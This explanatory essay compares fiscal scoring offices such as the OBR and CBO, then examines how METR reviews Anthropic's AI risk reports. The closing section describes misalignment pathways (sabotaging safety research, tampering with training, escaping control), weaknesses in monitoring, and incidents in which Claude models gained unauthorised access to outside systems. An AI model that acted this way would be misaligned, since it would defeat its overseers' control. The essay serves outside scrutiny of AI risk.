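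The OBR's most persistent error concerns productivity, the amount that workers produce per hour. Before the 2008 financial crisis, British productivity usually grew by about 2 per cent a year. It has grown much more slowly since, but the OBR repeatedly forecast that growth was about to recover. The OBR's *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025) acknowledges that these forecasts were too optimistic, and that over ten years the OBR cut its medium-term assumption from around 2.2 per cent a year to 1¼ per cent. Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* reports that the OBR cut its forecast again in November 2025, to 0.7 per cent for 2026, rising to 1.0 per cent by 2030.

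These differences compound. Productivity rises by 11.5 per cent over five years if it grows at 2.2 per cent a year, but by only 5.1 per cent if it grows at 1 per cent. Tax receipts depend on incomes and spending, so a government that plans on the higher rate and gets the lower one will collect several per cent less revenue than it expected.

*The Missing Link*, from Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), traces the over-optimism to an assumption by the OBR and most other forecasters that growth would return to its old average. They had not analysed why it had slowed. The Chancellor did not influence that assumption, and private forecasters with no stake in the budget made it too. Independence keeps a minister's hopes from shaping a forecast, but it does little to prevent a mistake that the whole profession is making. The mistake still suited ministers, because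 it made their debt targets look easier to meet than they were.

The OBR was also slow to correct it. Before the November revision, Christensen and Thwaites (2025) pointed out in *Trend setters* that the OBR had not changed this judgement significantly for eight years, and that the latest data were, if anything, slightly encouraging. By revising so late, the OBR risked giving up on a recovery just as it began.

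### Why a score is harder to check than a forecast

Critics of CBO often accept its forecasts but attack its scores. *Scoring the Score Keepers*, a report by OpenTheBooks, an American group that campaigns against government waste, calls the routine forecasts generally reliable but the scores of landmark laws "far off the mark".

A forecast of next year's deficit can be checked against a published figure within about eighteen months. A score compares the deficit if a bill becomes law with the deficit if it doesn't. Only one of these happens, so at best half of the comparison can be observed.

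The OBR faced this problem when it reviewed the October 2024 Budget. Some economists thought it had underestimated how much the extra spending would boost growth. Growth in 2025 was weaker than forecast, by about as much as the whole boost the OBR had expected. The OBR concluded that it had probably not underestimated the boost, but that it could not be sure without knowing how the economy would have done under the old plans.

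Some scores are easier to check than others. If a law creates a fund to pay for chemical spills where none existed, the cost without the law is zero, so the fund's accounts show what the law cost. Scores are harder to check when a law affects costs that were already changing.

### The 2010 health law

In March 2010 CBO estimated that the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health law, would reduce the number of uninsured people under 65 by 32 million in 2019, leaving about 23 million. It expected 24 million people to buy insurance through the law's new marketplaces and 16 million more to be covered by Medicaid and the related programme for children.

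In 2019 about 29 million people under 65 were uninsured, 6 million more than CBO had expected. Two events after the forecast account for much of the difference. In 2012 the Supreme Court made the Medicaid expansion optional for states, which CBO estimated would eventually leave about 3 million more people uninsured. The 2017 tax act then abolished the penalty for going without insurance, effective 2019, which CBO estimated would add another 4 million that year. The two estimates total about 7 million, more than the whole forecast error.

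But this defence of CBO's estimate relies on CBO's other estimates. In 2018 CBO decided that the penalty mattered about a third less than it had thought, and in 2019 the number of uninsured people rose by only about 1 million. If that rise was the whole first-year effect of ending the penalty, the ruling and the tax act explain about 4 million of the 6 million, and the other 2 million would be CBO's error.

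The total also hides larger errors that offset each other. Only about 10 million people had marketplace insurance in 2019, fewer than half of the 24 million CBO projected. CBO had expected the Supreme Court's ruling to push some people from Medicaid into the marketplaces, which makes the overestimate worse. But CBO clearly underestimated how many people would sign up for Medicaid in the states that expanded it. *New Legislation Seeks Greater Accountability for CBO’s Estimates*, from NTUF, the research arm of the National Taxpayers Union, points out that the expansion had enrolled 15 million people by 2019, although only about three-fifths of the states had adopted it. CBO's estimate of 16 million assumed that all of them would. The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because some of the 15 million already qualified under older state schemes.

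In *The CBO's Crystal Ball* (2015), Glied, Arora and Solís-Román compared CBO's projections with the results for 2014, the first year of full coverage. CBO had overestimated marketplace enrolment by 30 per cent and underestimated Medicaid enrolment by about 14 per cent, but it came closer than many other prominent forecasters. With correct figures for incomes and health care prices, its marketplace error would have fallen to 18 per cent.

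None of this tests the claim that mattered most in 2010, that the law would cover 32 million people who would otherwise have been uninsured. Testing it would require knowing how many people would have been uninsured in 2019 if the law hadn't passed, and surveys can only count how many actually were.

### The CBO Scoring Accountability Act

H.R. 2666, a bill from Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, would require CBO to compare the actual budgetary effects of major laws with its original estimates. If the two differed by more than 10 per cent, CBO would have to notify Congress and explain why. Federal agencies would have to supply the data.

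NTUF supports the bill because CBO's existing reviews rarely examine particular laws. It cites the electric vehicle tax credits in the 2022 climate law. The official score put the cost of the credits at about $14 billion over ten years. CBO has since raised its figure to around $200 billion, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model puts the cost at about twice that. Part of the increase came from a Treasury rule that opened the credits to leased cars.

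A review would have caught this error early, because a cost more than ten times too high is noticeable even without a precise counterfactual. But Congress repealed the credits in 2025, so the true ten-year cost will never be known, and we can only compare one estimate with another.

The 10 per cent trigger would also work badly for many large bills. A bill that spends $500 billion and raises $490 billion would have a score of $10 billion. If spending turned out 2 per cent higher, the bill would cost $20 billion, and the score would be off by 100 per cent even though CBO had estimated the spending very well. Also, for most laws, CBO would have to estimate the "actual" effect itself, using much the same methods as before.

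Reviews would be more useful if they compared the components of a score with what happened. An agency can count how many people claimed a benefit and how much each claim cost. An analyst who learns that twice as many people claimed as expected can correct the next estimate, even if the law's net effect on the deficit stays unknown. Regular reviews of this kind would also make it harder for politicians to cite only the errors that suit them.

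### Are independent forecasts less optimistic?

Jeffrey Frankel, a Harvard economist, studied official forecasts from 33 countries in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011). On average, governments expected faster growth and healthier budgets than they got, and the bias grew with distance:

| Years ahead | Overestimate of growth (percentage points) | Overestimate of the budget balance (share of national output) |
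|---|---|---|
| One | 0.4 | 0.2% |
| Two | 1.1 | 0.8% |
| Three | 1.8 | 1.5% |

The bias was worse in booms, when governments tended to assume the boom would last. It was also worse in euro countries, which had promised to keep their deficits below 3 per cent of national output. A government close to that limit could cut spending or raise its growth forecast, and raising the forecast was easier.

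Chile was the exception. Its government also had to meet a budget target, but panels of outside experts decided the two most important assumptions, trend economic growth and the long-run price of copper. Frankel found no excessive optimism in Chile's forecasts, even during the boom before 2008, when the country ran surpluses.

Evidence from one country is limited, so Frankel and Jesse Schreger looked more closely at the euro area in *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone* (2013). Governments already over the 3 per cent deficit limit were especially likely to forecast rapid improvements that did not happen. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent institution produced its own budget forecasts.

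IMF economists extended the comparison to fiscal councils in general. Debrun and Kinda (2014), in *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility*, linked better forecasts to councils with operational independence, a role in forecasting or assessing forecasts, and a strong public presence. Using a later version of the IMF's data on councils, Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, found what they called tentative evidence that governments with a council made more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and complied better with their fiscal rules.

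The main reason for caution is that countries don't adopt councils at random. Suppose voters, frightened by a debt crisis, elect a careful finance minister who makes the forecasts more cautious and also founds a council. Optimism will fall just as the council opens, even if the council has no effect. Researchers can allow for permanent differences between countries, such as Swedish caution or Greek debt, but that doesn't help when the government's attitude changes at the same time as the council is founded.

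Selection can also bias a simple comparison against councils, if governments in trouble are the ones pushed into having them. Ireland set up its council in 2011, during an international bailout. The effect of European rules adopted in 2013 is also hard to isolate. The rules obliged euro countries to use economic forecasts that were independently produced or endorsed, whether or not their governments were prudent, so selection should matter less. But they applied to all of these countries at once, which leaves few similar countries for comparison, and they did so while Europe was recovering from a crisis that had made every forecaster more cautious.

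A forecaster outside government may still share the government's bias. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal Forecast Errors*, examined forecasts for 15 European countries between 1999 and 2007. They found that the European Commission and the OECD, which did not answer to any one of these governments, made errors much like the governments' own. They attributed this to the international forecasters relying on national finance ministries for information and absorbing some of the ministries' optimism with it.

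## Political attacks on scoring offices and why some survive

An office that avoids a finance ministry's optimism will sooner or later publish a figure that a powerful politician doesn't want. Politicians have responded by questioning the office's honesty, replacing its head, cutting its money or staff, changing its rules, or setting up a rival. Most attacks on CBO and Britain's OBR have failed, but similar ones stripped Hungary's fiscal council of its staff and closed another of the US Congress's advisory offices.

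### Discrediting the scorer

On 1 June 2025 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said on Fox News that some of CBO's estimates were "wildly inaccurate". The House had just passed its version of that year's reconciliation bill, and Johnson objected that CBO assumed economic growth of only 1.8 per cent a year. The Washington Stand's *Pressure Growing on Hill for CBO Reforms* (2025) quotes another Republican blaming "partisan scoring". According to NOTUS's *Leavitt Dismisses CBO as a ‘Partisan’ Institution That Can’t Be Trusted*, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that no CBO employee had given money to a Republican since 2000 but that many had given to Democrats.

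CBO published its full estimate of the House bill on 4 June, after Johnson's interview. It found that the bill would add $2.4 trillion to deficits over ten years and leave 10.9 million more people without health insurance, as Mascaro (2025) reported for the Associated Press.

A higher growth forecast would not by itself have made the bill look cheaper, because CBO assumes the same economy with and without the bill. If people have $1,000 billion of taxable income, cutting the tax rate from 20 to 18 per cent costs $20 billion. If faster growth had already raised their income to $1,080 billion, the same cut would cost $21.6 billion. Growth lowers a bill's estimated cost only if the bill causes that growth, which Johnson also claimed when he called the bill "jet fuel" for the economy.

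CBO and the Joint Committee on Taxation tested this claim in their dynamic estimate two weeks later. Including economic effects raised the cost to $2.8 trillion (Fortune, 2025), mainly because the bill would push up interest rates, adding $441 billion to the interest on debt already in the baseline.

That result would not satisfy William Beach, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. He argues that CBO's models return the economy to its old path whatever Congress does. If he is right, CBO's dynamic estimates understate growth as well. Beach wants outside economists to audit the models, which could at least narrow the disagreement.

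The donations are much weaker evidence. They suggest how some staff vote, but bias in the scores would show up as errors that consistently hurt one party. CBO's forecast errors resemble those of private forecasters and the White House under both parties. Its director, Phillip Swagel, served in the Treasury under President George W. Bush, and a Republican senator picked him for CBO.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, objected to CBO's baseline because it did not assume that the 2017 tax cuts would continue. That February, a conservative researcher had listed other doubtful assumptions for a House panel, including that one-off emergency spending would recur every year and grow with inflation. These are fair complaints about the conventions, but Congress, not CBO, wrote those conventions. Richard Stern of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative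 think tank, supports reform but defended CBO against the charge that it missed the growth that followed the 2017 tax cuts. He said that congressional rules had kept this growth out of the score, and that the economic outlook CBO published soon afterwards, which included it, was "pretty spot-on".

Democrats have attacked CBO too. In 1977 it angered their House leaders by reporting that President Jimmy Carter's energy plan would save less than he claimed. In 2009 Douglas Elmendorf, then CBO's director, told senators that the health bills before Congress would not slow the growth of federal health spending. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, suggested that Elmendorf run for Congress. Elmendorf later told the UK's Treasury Committee about a senator who had said to a CBO director, "You are not God." Elmendorf agreed. When party leaders asked him whether they could do something,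 he would tell them they could, since the decision was theirs.

### Replacing the head

After Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections, June O'Neill replaced Robert Reischauer as CBO's director in early 1995. Reischauer's CBO had damaged President Bill Clinton's health plan, so the Republicans had little reason to complain about him. O'Neill was an adjunct scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, according to the Congressional Research Service. By 1998 Republican leaders were complaining that her forecasts were too gloomy, and she left after one term.

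Keith Hall, another Republican choice, became CBO director in 2015. Two years later CBO estimated that the Republican plan to replace President Obama's health law would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026. Republicans had chosen the director but still did not get the scores they wanted, probably because the analysts and their models stayed when the director changed.

In 2025 the chairman of one conservative group told The Washington Stand that Congress should "appoint a new director and DOGE the place", a reference to the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit. Neither chamber removed Swagel, who is still CBO director in December 2026. Roll Call reported that the Republican senator Deb Fischer asked him about cybersecurity at a Senate hearing on CBO's budget that year. The incoming Democratic majorities will probably decide whether he stays.

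The November 2026 nomination of Eric Ueland, a White House budget official, to head the Government Accountability Office (GAO) fits the same method, and Democrats called him "a fox in the henhouse" (Rosenberg). His confirmation was in doubt by 24 November, according to *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* (Heckman, 2026).

### Cutting money and staff

After CBO's health estimates in 2017, some House Republicans proposed abolishing the 89-person division that prepares most of its cost estimates and having CBO collect figures from think tanks instead. The Republican-controlled House rejected the idea 309 to 116. In 2025, House members tried to cut GAO's funding nearly in half and to require Congress's approval before it could sue over withheld money. That also failed, according to Roll Call.

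Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain new technologies and the choices they raised, but stopped funding it in 1995. The office had about 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year, close to CBO's budget at the time. A board with equal numbers from each party and each chamber oversaw it. The new Republican majority had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and some Republicans still resented the office's doubts about President Reagan's missile defence programme. Others complained that its studies often arrived too late to affect a vote. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, led an effort to save a smaller version. The House supported him, but the final spending bill left the office out. It closed that September, although Congress never repealed the law that created it.

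In October 2008, during an election campaign and less than a year into the job, Canada's first Parliamentary Budget Officer (PBO), Kevin Page, estimated that the war in Afghanistan could cost Canada up to C$18 billion by 2011, far more than the public had been told. He had expected a budget of C$2.8 million for the following year, but the Library of Parliament, which then housed his office, held it to C$1.8 million, too little to hire the analysts he had planned for. In 2009 a committee of both chambers recommended restoring the money but wanted Page to accept more control from the librarian. He eventually got the full amount, and in 2011 he published a cost estimate for new fighter jets that was well above the government's.

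Hungary's parliament set up a Fiscal Council during the financial crisis of 2008, when the country needed an international bailout. The council had three members with nine-year terms, a few dozen staff and a respected chairman, György Kopits, who had worked at the IMF. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution. The council criticised the new government's budget as opaque, and parliament then removed nearly all of the council's funding. The staff left and the members lost their posts.

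The council that replaced it consists of the central bank governor, the head of the state audit office and a chair whom the president appoints. Orbán gave the council a constitutional power to block any budget that would break the national debt rule, but he also removed the people who could have advised it on when to do so, and it has almost no analysts of its own. Robert Chote, the OBR's first full-time chair, told the Treasury Committee that only one of the world's 55 fiscal councils can hold up a budget. That council is Hungary's, and it did not block any of Orbán's budgets during the 2010s.

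### Changing the rules and building rivals

A majority can also keep the office intact but use other numbers. The Senate did this in 2025 when it adopted its Budget Committee chairman's baseline. In 2026 the House majority assumed growth of 2.6 per cent a year in its budget plan, against CBO's 1.8, according to Legis1, a site that follows Congress. After ten years, the economy would be about 8 per cent larger than at CBO's rate, and tax revenue would probably be higher by a similar share. The House could therefore plan for much smaller deficits without cutting spending.

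Some proposed rules could help CBO or overburden it. One Republican bill would require CBO to update its baseline more often. Jodey Arrington, the House Budget Committee's chairman, supports this because without current data "we're flying blind". At a hearing in November 2025, members also pressed Swagel to accept an independent audit (House Budget Committee, *Top Moments*, 2025). Both requests are reasonable, but they would take time from staff who already have hundreds of bills waiting.

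In June 2025 Beach was building and hiring for the Fiscal Lab on Capitol Hill, a research foundation that he said would "directly compete with the CBO". Like other private estimators, it lacks official standing and CBO's access to confidential data, so it could take over CBO's role only with help from Congress.

### The OBR's early release and its chair's resignation

The most damaging episode in the OBR's history began when it mistakenly left its Budget report accessible on its website before publication. On 26 November 2025, about an hour before Rachel Reeves began her Budget speech, outsiders opened the report by guessing its address, which followed the same pattern as the previous report's. It contained the main measures and the new forecast, so journalists could report the Budget before the Chancellor announced it.

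The OBR's non-executive members led an inquiry that reported on 1 December. They did not have time to examine earlier forecasts in depth and called for an urgent forensic review of them, which the government promised to carry out, according to Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts Debate* (2025). The National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, led a second investigation.

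Richard Hughes, the OBR's chair, resigned the same day. The office had just contradicted Treasury briefings about its forecasts, and the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, accused Reeves of using Hughes as a human shield. No evidence has emerged that ministers forced him out. In the Treasury's announcement, *Update on the Chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)* (2025), Reeves thanked him and promised to protect the OBR's independence.

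Parliament created the OBR to take forecasts away from the Treasury, but the OBR's new publishing arrangements were not ready by March 2026, so it depended on the Treasury to publish its next forecast. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, stressed that the Treasury had not interfered with the contents.

On 12 December 2025 the Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into the OBR's first 15 years. In its September 2026 report, the committee rejected any fundamental change to the OBR's position or independence. Hillier denied that the OBR was "a wielder of dark powers" and blamed Chancellors for leaving themselves thin margins. The committee recommended an extra ten-year forecast, which would not count towards the fiscal rules, to show the benefits of policies that take longer than five years to work. Chote had told the MPs that an earlier Chancellor considered ten-year forecasts but dropped the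 idea. He thought one obstacle was that the government was reluctant to spell out its tax and spending policies that far ahead.

### The case against the OBR

Dan Davies, a British writer on finance, was not persuaded by the committee. He argues that some messengers really are bad, and that British fiscal policy has been worse since 2010 than it was before. That comparison is limited evidence, because the OBR's years include a pandemic and two energy shocks. Critics can find more specific evidence in the OBR's forecasting record. Hughes told the committee that the OBR had been more accurate and less biased than the Treasury over the first three years of a forecast, but less accurate in years four and five. The fiscal rules have depended on those later years for much of the OBR's existence.

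Hughes blamed the OBR's forecast errors on its over-optimism about productivity and on the spending plans it had to accept from governments. He said that departmental spending accounted for all of the error in recent borrowing forecasts four and five years ahead. The OBR now has a legal right to replace those plans with its own estimate, but Chote is wary of using the right that way. He thinks predicting what future governments will spend would pull the OBR into politics, and that it should accept the stated plans and explain the risk. Hughes's approach should produce better forecasts, but a minister could then accuse the OBR of writing government policy.

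Another criticism is that the OBR's methods distract ministers from the economy. In 2022 it began to explain more openly how it credits policies with raising growth. Hughes said departments then "overwhelmed" it with proposals, most of which would have a tiny effect. The OBR had counted 19 policies before it set a minimum effect of 0.1 per cent of national output. Only six of the 19 met that minimum. Officials had spent time seeking credit in a forecast when they could have been designing better policies. Chote added that the Treasury never brought him a paper saying an earlier policy was working less well than expected.

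Taking the official forecast away from the OBR might reduce the blame it receives. Laura van Geest, who used to run the Dutch fiscal office, told the committee that the OBR is easier to blame because it produces the official forecast. In the Netherlands, the government makes its own budget forecast using the fiscal office's economic figures. Chote objects that councils that only check a ministry's forecast often have to fight for information, while the OBR works through the numbers with the government in private. The change could therefore leave the OBR with less information.

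### Why some offices survive

Most explanations fit CBO well, but the other cases are less tidy:

| | Angered both sides of politics | Who needed its work | Lenders cared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, 2025 | Yes | Both parties in Congress | Little sign of it | Survived |
| OBR, 2025–26 | Yes | Chancellors, more than MPs | Yes | Survived |
| Canada's PBO, 2009 | Not yet | Opposition parties | No | Money restored |
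| Hungary's Fiscal Council, 2010 | Barely had time | Opposition parties | Yes | Lost its staff |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1995 | Mainly Republicans | Some committees | No | Closed |

An office that annoys both parties at different times also produces findings that help both. At the November 2025 hearing, Republicans publicised CBO's finding that their reconciliation act would lower health insurance premiums. Brendan Boyle, the committee's senior Democrat, used CBO's analysis to argue that Republican policies would raise families' costs, according to House Budget Committee Democrats' *At Budget Hearing, Boyle Slams Republican Affordability and Health Care Crisis* (2025). A party that destroyed CBO would lose analysis it expects to need in opposition. But Canada's PBO recovered its funding without this protection. The same party had governed throughout the office's short life, so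 it had not had time to prove useful to each party in turn.

Usefulness explains more about why some offices survive, and 1995 offers the best comparison. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment that year but kept CBO, although the two cost about the same. That autumn, it kept insisting that Clinton balance the budget using CBO's figures instead of his own. Congress needed scores to enforce its budget rules and bargain with the president, but no procedure required a technology assessment. Members who missed the closed office's reports could also turn to the Congressional Research Service or the National Academies.

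Permanent staff help an office survive a change of director, as CBO did in 1995, but not the loss of its budget. The Office of Technology Assessment and Hungary's council both had experienced analysts until their legislatures withdrew their funding.

The idea that governments spare scoring offices because they fear lenders fits the OBR, particularly since the 2022 mini-budget, but it doesn't fit Hungary. Moody's, a credit rating agency, cut Hungary's rating by two notches in December 2010 and to junk a year later, yet Orbán did not bring back the council's staff. Moody's also had many reasons for the downgrades besides the council. In the United States, nobody has shown that the 2025 campaign against CBO moved bond prices.

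Outside allies seem to matter most when they come from the attackers' own side. Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, told the November 2025 hearing that CBO makes Congress much less dependent on the executive branch for information (Couchman, 2025, in *Further opportunities for the Congressional Budget Office to support Congress*). The National Taxpayers Union also wants a stronger CBO. Their support gives Republicans a reason to keep CBO even if they dislike its scores. But such support is not always enough, since Houghton, also a Republican, could not save the Office of Technology Assessment.

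Whether an office survived may depend more on how many people had to agree to an attack than on how many supporters the office had. In Canada, Stephen Harper's Conservatives had no majority in the House of Commons in 2009, so opposition parties could press for funding for Page's office. Weakening CBO by law normally requires the agreement of both chambers of Congress and the president, and in 2017 even the House refused. In Hungary, Orbán needed only his own party's support. A British government with a secure majority could repeal the OBR's founding law almost as easily, but every government since 2022 has kept it, and the OBR produced the official forecast for the October 2026 Budget.

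## Who checks AI developers' risk claims today

Anyone scoring AI risk claims would start with documents like Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. The 186-page report covers the models the company had by 15 July, including one unreleased model. Anthropic considers misalignment (AI acting on aims its developers did not intend), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, and grades the risks in words. Most of the published outside checks on Anthropic's reports come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models by agreement with their developers.

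### What Anthropic claims about misalignment

Anthropic breaks down the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment in its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and an internal one it calls Model 2. In simplified form, the calculation in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is:

expected harm = harm through eight listed pathways + harm through any other pathway + harm from misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately

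The eight pathways include a model deliberately doing poor work on safety research, tampering with the training of later models, and escaping the company's control. Anthropic divides the harm from these pathways among three kinds of misalignment. For each kind, it multiplies three factors, which are roughly how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it could do, and how likely the safeguards are to fail.

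| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Potential harm | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, across most situations | Very low | No grade | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in certain situations | Low, graded together with harm | Low, graded together with likelihood | Low |

Readers can't multiply a "very low" chance of widespread misalignment by a "somewhat low" chance that safeguards would fail, because each phrase could mean very different numbers. If "very low" means 1 in 100 and "somewhat low" means 40 per cent, the chance of widespread misalignment getting past the safeguards is 0.4 per cent. If they mean 1 in 1,000 and 20 per cent, the chance is 0.02 per cent, a twentieth as much.

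It is also hard to tell how Anthropic reached "very low". It gives four arguments against severe, widespread misalignment. It says two make such misalignment "unlikely", two make it only "somewhat unlikely", and all four together make it "very unlikely". That conclusion can be sound if the arguments are independent. If a sceptic starts at even odds and thinks each argument cuts the odds to a quarter, four independent arguments bring them down to 1 to 256, or about 0.4 per cent. If all four rely on the same evidence, the odds should fall only once, to 1 to 4, or 20 per cent.

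The real arguments overlap to some extent because much of the case depends on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. If the claim is true, a lack of bad behaviour in the records is good evidence that little occurred. Otherwise, several grades in the table are too low. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its assessment.

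### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its grade for misalignment risk from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, but said the evidence could still plausibly support "very low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). A reader cannot tell from these grades whether Anthropic thinks the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold. By contrast, when the British government's margin for meeting its main fiscal rule fell from £22 billion to £15 billion, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) published how much each cause contributed to the fall.

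Anthropic also revised its earlier assessment of known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that one of its classifiers, which automatically screen for dangerous requests, had left a gap for eleven months. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but the original assessment had relied for months on a safeguard that was not fully working, and no outsider had noticed.

Anthropic comes closest to giving a checkable number on AI research, with a claim that an outsider with the right data could dispute. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

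Other developers mostly publish claims about whether a model has reached a defined level of dangerous capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework set these levels, and the companies assess each new model against them to determine which safeguards it needs. Neither framework requires the company to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

Individual employees sometimes give their own estimates of AI risk. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports one. That estimate is a personal view about AI in general, while Anthropic's "low" rating covers particular models up to a particular date, so the two don't contradict each other. But Anthropic's report contains no figure to compare with the researcher's.

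### METR's reviews, October 2025 to June 2026

METR's reviews of these reports began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025). The report assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and similar models would, on their own, take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe, and described that risk as "very low, but not fully negligible".

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted draft, a critique by another Anthropic team, sample data from its alignment tests and some earlier internal evidence. METR also sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Anthropic replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for what it writes may learn to leave things out of its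 reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

This resembles the exchanges over costings between the OBR and government departments, where most corrections happen before the public sees anything. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues, and the final version listed three. But METR had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of the effective computing power used to train each model. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published.

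METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It called the risk "low" in its summary, and later in the same document agreed that the risk from internal use was "very low". Nobody objected to this in 2025, but ten months later the difference between those two grades was the main news about misalignment in Anthropic's report.

The two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed the text before METR published it. Anthropic made no changes. METR understood the purpose as protecting confidential information, but that understanding was informal.

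In March 2026 METR reviewed two versions of a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR found the evidence in the later version generally clear but wanted more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse and that answers to such surveys are often unreliable. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had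 automated any key field of research.

That review is the closest to a re-estimate, because METR based its verdict partly on evidence that Anthropic had not offered. But METR still gave the verdict in Anthropic's terms, by agreeing with "very low". A fiscal scorer doing the same would reject a department's calculation, redo part of it, and report only that the total looked about right.

METR is also running out of tests hard enough to measure the strongest models. In June it gave Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR (2026) could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from these results. It judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

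### The reviews of October and November 2026

The first review of the August report came out on 20 October and covered misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

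METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

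METR and Anthropic therefore agreed on "low" for rather different reasons, which a single grade doesn't show. If the risk is low because a model's abilities are limited, the risk may rise with each more capable model, even if the safeguards stay as good as they are now.

METR published two more documents on 5 November, both about AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which the company is supposed to take the danger more seriously. This is probably the most consequential disagreement in the series, because it concerns a threshold that can trigger action, not just the wording used to describe the risk.

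The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assesses how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that could help competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

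Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help rivals do the same. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot choose between them without seeing the evidence. They have the same problem as someone who doubts a tax score from the Joint Committee on Taxation but cannot see the elasticities behind it.

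### Embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee has. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 and announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started work on these terms. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

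According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR's six-person team has company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's conclusions but can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. The November documents suggest that this power matters a good deal. In October, when METR had seen only the report, Anthropic had a veto but redacted nothing. Deeper access gives METR better evidence, but more of it is likely to be secret.

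Preparing for an outside check can reveal incidents a developer missed, even before the evaluators have read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to give METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

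METR also worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside AI companies. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve what non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. In October METR tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The public learns more from these exercises than from the companies' own statements, but METR needed the companies' cooperation for each one.

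### Is METR independent enough?

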